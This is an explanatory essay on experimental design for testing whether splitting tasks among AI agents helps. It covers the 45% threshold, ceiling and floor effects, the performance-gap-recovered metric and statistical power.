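The exact single-agent score above which adding agents stops helping is uncertain. In standardised units, the estimated effect of adding agents is 0.040 minus 0.236 times the single-agent score, which reaches zero at a score of 0.17, or about 45%. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 is held fixed, that interval puts the threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it. The decline in benefit as single-agent scores rise was no longer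 statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Teams also took more turns, 27.7 for the centrally coordinated design compared with 7.2 for a single agent, although Kim and colleagues report equal budgets for reasoning tokens.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why gains might fade, though it doesn't explain why they would fade at 45%. In its model, a hierarchy of agents approaches a maximum accuracy, after which adding agents or layers helps little. Further improvement requires clearer communication or workers whose errors are less alike.

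Plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score can produce a decline from luck alone. If the single agent happens to do well on the day, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down. Yang and Shi show that if a fraction λ of the variation in measured single-agent scores is real, and the true slope is β, the plot will have a slope of

λβ − (1 − λ)

When λ is 0.8 and the true slope is zero, the plotted slope is −0.2. Measuring each model's ability on different tasks removes this bias.

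Yang and Shi used that method in a preregistered test of the 45% rule. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations in which an agent handled customers' requests about flights, shopping or telephone service. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that passed the technical checks, and about the same in the other. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, and the rule therefore predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

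The team could use four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, so a smaller token limit doesn't explain its losses, though many teams still ran out. With no limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens. The main weakness is that the planner couldn't see the tool descriptions. Yang and Shi built a partial fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it, so a better team might have done better. The team also gained 10 points in the combination closest to 45% when a different model played the simulated customer.

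The 45% rule is therefore a rough guide to when a team is unlikely to help, not a test of whether a task is too hard for one worker. A single agent that scores 34% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a team may still do no better. These studies also provide little evidence about workers who can each see only part of a task, because the single agent had full access. A team that can't beat such an agent might still do much more than any of its members could alone under a strict limit.

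### How long a verified task stays hard

Evidence that a task is too hard for one model can go out of date with the next model release. In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test in which a model must process data that fills its context window. Earlier models had scored less than 40%. A decomposition that raised one of those models to 70% would have looked like a large success, but Mythos alone scores 10 points higher.

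The older finding would still show what the earlier model could do with and without a team, but researchers can't reuse the task in a new experiment and assume that it still needs a team. GPQA lost its usefulness in the same way, though more slowly, and leading models now answer it almost perfectly.

A new test can depart from GPQA's recipe by giving up text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or human experts who outperform AI, and the choice affects which other checks remain possible in a decomposition experiment. In a picture-based example from Epoch AI, models had to match the parts of an IKEA product to steps in the instructions. Leading models scored around 40%, and informal trials suggested that people could finish in well under half an hour, so such a task still has a full-access reference. Work that is hard to grade makes every score noisier, including the baseline, and makes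 the repeated-attempts formula harder to apply because nobody can quickly pick out the correct answer.

The original worker may also become unavailable. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before Kim and colleagues could run it on two of their six benchmarks. Yang and Shi lost access to one version of Qwen3.5-4B partway through their work and switched to a later build, which they excluded from their main analysis. An experimenter repeating a baseline years later needs a saved copy of the model, or at least its recorded answers.

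Whenever the worker changes, even to a new version of the same model, researchers need to measure the unassisted baseline again, with the new model's own tools, reasoning settings and token limits. They also need to repeat the separate attempts that match the team's total effort, and the test without the text.

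## How ceiling and floor effects make a result uninformative

The unassisted baseline and the team's score both affect what a decomposition experiment can show. If workers already score near the top on their own, a team has little room to do better. If the workers and the team both score near chance, researchers can't tell from the scores why the team failed.

| Unassisted baseline | Team scores high | Team scores low |
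|---|---|---|
| Near the top | No evidence that splitting helps, because one worker could do the task alone | Splitting made the work worse on this task, but might still help on a harder one |
| In between | Splitting helped, if luck can't explain the gain and separate attempts with the same total effort do worse | Splitting gave no large benefit, if the experiment had enough questions to detect one |
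| Near chance | The best evidence that a team can do what one worker can't, again if separate attempts do worse | Uninformative, because the method, the task or the workers' skill could be at fault |

In the middle row, a low score means one no higher than the baseline.

When a single agent already does a job well, a team's lower score does give some evidence of how much splitting the work harms performance. In Yang and Shi's customer-service tests, teams usually did worse than single agents that were already good at the job. They point out that customers reveal information one turn at a time, so nobody can divide the job in advance. Their result is therefore weak evidence about work that is easy to divide, such as reading several unrelated documents.

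### When everyone scores near the floor

Experimenters want each worker to score low alone, because a team's success then can't come from one able member. But a task too hard for any single worker may also be too hard for the team. In Ought's relay, for example, clumsy handovers, unsuitable puzzles and weak programmers would all have produced similarly low scores.

Other measurements can narrow down the cause. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment divided evidence about four candidates among five agents. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, the team answered none of 50 questions correctly. A single copy of the model with all the evidence answered all 50 correctly, so neither the questions nor the model's reasoning caused the failure. Private thinking made up 94% of the characters the agents wrote, which suggests that they told each other too little.

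The smaller Llama model failed for a different reason. About 79% of its first answers named the wrong candidate that the shared evidence favoured. When all five agents agreed on that candidate, an agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time after reading real messages, compared with 63% after reading messages copied from unrelated questions. The discussion was reinforcing the agents' shared mistake. An experimenter who saw only the final scores could not have known that the two teams needed different fixes.

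Near the floor, a small improvement is easier to detect on questions that require a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. Suppose workers acting alone solve none of 100 written-answer questions. If a team solves six, luck is an unlikely explanation. On 100 four-option questions where workers acting alone score 25, a team would need about 40 correct answers to provide equally strong evidence, because guessing makes scores vary more.

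### When everyone scores near the ceiling

*SimGuide* (2026) shows how a test can stop detecting differences between methods as models improve. It compares several ways of describing a user's preferences to an AI agent that plans tasks. The researchers made five comparisons with each of three models. All five differences were statistically significant with Llama 3.3 70B, three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the three comparisons that were not significant with Claude were between conditions in which most tasks had a perfect score.

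*SimGuide* attributes the pattern to the test rather than to the descriptions. This is plausible, but a stronger model might also depend less on a well-organised description, which would make the true differences smaller. Harder tasks would help separate these explanations, because if the differences returned, the ceiling had been hiding them.

Researchers can also add control conditions to find out whether a null result comes from a ceiling. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), AI tutors used different strategies to correct a simulated student's mistaken idea about mathematics, and the choice of strategy made little difference. One possible reason was that the simulated student could improve only so far, whatever the tutor did. The researchers therefore tested the student in three conditions on 106 scenarios:

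- Without the mistaken idea, the student succeeded 98.1% of the time.
- With the mistaken idea and no tutoring, it succeeded 6.6% of the time.
- With the mistaken idea and tutoring, it succeeded 81.3% of the time.

The student clearly responds to tutoring, so *MisconceptDialogue* argues that a simple ceiling doesn't explain the null result. The argument is good but incomplete, because tutoring had already covered 75 of the 92 available points and even a perfect strategy could have added only 17 more. The controls show that the test can distinguish tutoring from no tutoring, which is easier than distinguishing between two good strategies.

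Ceiling effects also make it hard to tell when teams stop helping. Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent scores above about 45%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi objects that gains in percentage points must shrink near 100%, even if a team helps just as much by another measure. If a team multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.5, a score of 50% would rise to 60%, but a score of 93% would rise only to about 95%.

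Measuring gains in odds avoids this problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did so for 235 comparisons from four studies and found no sign of a break at 45%. However, a ceiling can't explain everything that Kim and colleagues found, because it can reduce a gain to nothing but can't turn it into a loss. On their software and terminal tasks, teams gained an average of 5.6 points when the single agent scored below 45% and lost an average of 13.9 points when it scored higher. Each of those scores came from only 20 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

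### Performance gap recovered

A gain of ten points means more when only 15 were available than when 50 were. Performance gap recovered takes this into account by dividing the gain by the headroom:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for experiments in which a weak AI model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The baseline is the weak model's score, and the reference is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. A result of 0 means the method did no better than the baseline, and 1 means it matched the reference.

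Bowman and colleagues did not report this figure for their 2022 sandwiching experiment, but their scores are enough to calculate it.

| | Alone | With the model | Reference | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, one person | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 28.2 / 44.9 ≈ 63% |
| QuALITY, vote of four | 50.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 36.0 / 43.5 ≈ 83% |
| MMLU, one person | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90% | 18.2 / 32.8 ≈ 55% |
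| MMLU, vote of four | 66.0% | 78.0% | 90% | 12.0 / 24.0 = 50% |

The method and the baseline should involve the same number of people. On MMLU, comparing the assisted vote of 78.0% with one unassisted person would raise the result from 50% to 63%, because it would credit the model with the improvement from voting alone.

The reference score matters just as much, because a low one makes a method look better. The 90% for MMLU is only an estimate. If experts would score 80%, one person with the model has recovered 80% of the gap, but if they would score 95%, that person has recovered only 48%. An experimenter who recruits careless experts will therefore report a better result. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from a vote of three readers. If one reader working alone would score 88%, one person with the model has recovered 72% of the gap rather than 63%.

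The measure becomes unstable when headroom is small. If *H* is the headroom and *P* is the performance gap recovered, small errors in the three scores have these effects:

- An error of one point in the method's score changes *P* by 1/*H*.
- The same error in the baseline changes it by (1 − *P*)/*H*.
- The same error in the reference changes it by *P*/*H*.

Suppose each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 3 points, the errors are independent, and *P* is one half. The standard error of *P* is √(3² + 1.5² + 1.5²)/*H*, or about 3.7/*H*. This is 8 percentage points when there are 45 points of headroom, but 73 percentage points when there are only 5. With so little headroom, a method that closes half the gap could easily appear to close all of it, or to do harm.

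*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this concern about its own mathematics test, which had 500 questions. The researchers repeated the measurement with about ten times as many questions. The weak model's score fell from 11.4% to 9.3%, and the reference rose from 19.6% to 20.1%. These small changes widened the gap between the two scores by almost a third. A method that beat the weak model by five percentage points would have recovered 61% of the gap on the smaller test and 46% on the larger one. The researchers still judged the smaller test reliable, because their method's results were similar on both.

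If the baseline is higher than the reference, the formula's denominator is negative, so a better method gets a worse figure. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases. When Burns and colleagues combined results from many language tasks, they reported the median, which is less vulnerable than an average to an extreme figure from a single task with tiny headroom.

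A baseline below chance can also make a team appear to have recovered part of the performance gap when it scored worse than random guessing. In the Llama version of the divided-evidence test, separate workers scored 1.0%, the team 18.2% and a worker with all the evidence 92.5%. By the formula, the team recovered 19% of the gap, but its score was below the 25% expected from guessing. With chance as the baseline, the gap recovered is −10%. Researchers should therefore report the three scores and the score expected from guessing alongside the performance gap recovered.

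### How wrong answers in the key lower the maximum

The highest attainable score on a test may be well below 100%. On the complete GPQA set, experts and question writers could agree on the answers to about 74% of the questions. If the other 26% are all flawed, someone who knows the science perfectly would match the answer key on the first 74%. On the flawed questions, that person might always reject the key's answer and score nothing, or might find no good option, guess, and match the key a quarter of the time. The realistic maximum would then be between 74% and about 80%.

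An experimenter who assumes that the highest achievable score is 100% when it is actually lower will underrate a good method. Suppose non-experts score 34% alone and 70% as a team. That 36-point gain is 55% of the possible improvement if the ceiling is 100%, but 90% if the ceiling is 74%.

A score above the maximum is possible but needs an explanation. To score 90% on the complete set, a model would have to match the key on at least 16 of the 26 flawed questions in every 100, whereas guessing would match six or seven. As with the Diamond subset, perhaps fewer questions are flawed than the estimate implies, or the key was in the model's training data, or the model worked out what the writers meant. It could do that when the mistakes are predictable, such as common misconceptions and obvious typing errors. Models that score above the maximum may still differ in ability, but part of the difference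 in their scores will come from how well they predict other people's mistakes.

A wrong answer key can bias a decomposition experiment against careful work. A team that checks every step and reaches the true answer is marked wrong, while a single model that shares the misconception behind the key is marked right.

The 74% maximum doesn't apply to the Diamond subset, so a model that scores 96% there hasn't necessarily predicted anybody's mistakes.

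### How many questions an experiment needs

Even when the baseline leaves plenty of room, an experiment may have too few questions to detect a real gain. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. If each arm (condition) uses its own random sample of questions, and the true scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of questions needed per arm is

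*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the two percentages above. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, an experiment needs

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 questions per arm

and to detect a rise from 93% to 96% it needs

7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.0384) / 0.03² ≈ 903.

A rise from 93% to 96% removes 43% of errors, while a rise from 50% to 60% removes only 20%. Yet detecting the first rise takes about 900 questions per arm, more than twice as many as the second. The same arithmetic applies near zero, so detecting a rise from 4% to 7% also takes about 900 questions per arm.

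Many experiments are much smaller. Bowman and colleagues used 100 questions in each condition, and GPQA Diamond has 198.

| Questions per arm | Chance of detecting 50% against 60% | Chance of detecting 93% against 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 15% |
| 198 | 52% | 26% |
| 385 | 80% | 45% |
| 903 | 99% | 80% |

With 100 questions per arm and a baseline of 50%, a gain has to be about 19 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The gains of 28 and 18 points in the 2022 experiment were large enough to detect, but an assistant that helped half as much could easily have produced an unclear result.

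Flawed questions also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 26% of the questions are flawed and everyone matches the answer key on a quarter of them by luck. A rise from 50% to 60% on the sound questions then appears as a rise from 43.5% to 50.9% overall, and detecting it takes about 710 questions per arm instead of 385.

These calculations assume that each question is an independent test. Questions about the same story are not independent, because a reader who misunderstands the story may miss several of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the size of this effect for some Anthropic models. Accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, the high-school part of the RACE reading test, and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many more questions per passage. A QuALITY experiment should therefore use many stories,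 not just many questions. Four people's answers to the same question are not four independent tests either.

Experimenters who try several ways of splitting a task are also more likely to get a false positive. If five methods have no effect and each is tested independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to work. After *evalci* (2026) corrected for multiple comparisons in a public ranking of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

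### Using the same questions in both arms

Some of the noise in an experiment comes from one arm getting easier questions by chance. Researchers can remove this noise by giving both arms the same questions and comparing the results question by question. When answers are either right or wrong, the difference between the arms then depends only on the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong.

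Suppose that in every 100 questions, a team correctly answers 20 that one worker would miss and misses 10 that the worker would get right. The score rises by ten points, and the two arms differ on 30% of the questions. Detecting this gain takes about 228 questions if both arms answer the same ones, compared with 385 per arm if they answer separate ones. If a team instead raises the score from 93% to 96% by gaining four questions in every 100 and losing one, it takes about 430 shared questions, compared with 903 per arm.

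How much pairing reduces the variance of the difference between the arms depends on how consistently each arm answers. Miller considers a case where scores don't vary randomly within a question and the two arms' scores are moderately correlated across questions (0.5). By the paper's formula, pairing then halves the variance, although its worked example gives a reduction of only a third because of an arithmetic error. But if each arm gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, with the same underlying pattern of difficulty, the reduction is only a sixth, because most of the noise then comes from chance in individual answers, which pairing can't remove.

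Repeated answers reduce this remaining noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, a paired experiment with one answer per question can reliably detect differences as small as 12.9 points. With ten answers per question in each arm, it can detect differences as small as 6.8 points. These figures correct the same slip (the paper prints 13.2 and 7.5). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that variation in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can allow an experiment to detect differences several times smaller.

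This is easier with models than with people. Someone who has answered a question alone will remember it when it comes up again in a team, so the solo and team arms need different people, and differences between them add noise. Researchers can still pair the results by question if they assign people to the arms at random.

A null result is also more useful when a paper reports the scores and an interval, not just "no significant difference". Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the estimated score of a vote that used as many tokens, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Debate scored 56.7% and the vote 58.1%. The 95% interval for the difference (debate minus vote) ran from −6.5 to +3.5 points. The baseline was far from either end of the scale, so a ceiling doesn't explain the result, and the interval makes it unlikely that debate improves the score by more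 than 3.5 points.

### Choosing tasks and limits that can show a difference

The easiest safeguard is a pilot test. With 50 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, which is too wide to measure headroom but narrow enough to rule out a baseline of 90%. The pilot should include the team as well as the lone workers, because the uninformative case at the bottom of the table arises when both fail. It should also test single steps.

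Questions should cover a range of difficulty, because a middling average can hide both a ceiling and a floor in the same test. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every worker can answer 45 of them while no team can answer another 45. If workers get half of the remaining ten right, the baseline is 50%, which looks ideal, but the best possible team would score only 55%. Reporting how many questions everyone got right and how many nobody did would reveal the problem. *SimGuide* similarly recommends reporting the number of perfect scores alongside the average.

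Researchers should also test the same task under several limits. Splitting is most likely to show a benefit between a limit too tight even for the team and one that lets a worker succeed alone, and few experimenters can guess where that range will be. The choice of limit can even reverse a conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed Tran and Kiela's comparison of single agents and teams on questions with several reasoning steps. Teams were 7.7 points ahead on average with 100 thinking tokens, 1.2 points behind with 500, and 2.3 to 3.5 points behind with 1,000 to 10,000. An experiment with only the smallest limit would have shown teams ahead, although neither side could finish its reasoning at that limit.

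Researchers should break results down by difficulty, because averaging in very easy and very hard questions can hide a gain on the middling ones. To avoid a selection effect, they can use half of a model's solo attempts to sort the questions and the other half as the baseline. The breakdown also requires a larger test. Dividing 400 questions into four difficulty levels leaves 100 in each, which is too few to reliably detect a ten-point gain at any one level.
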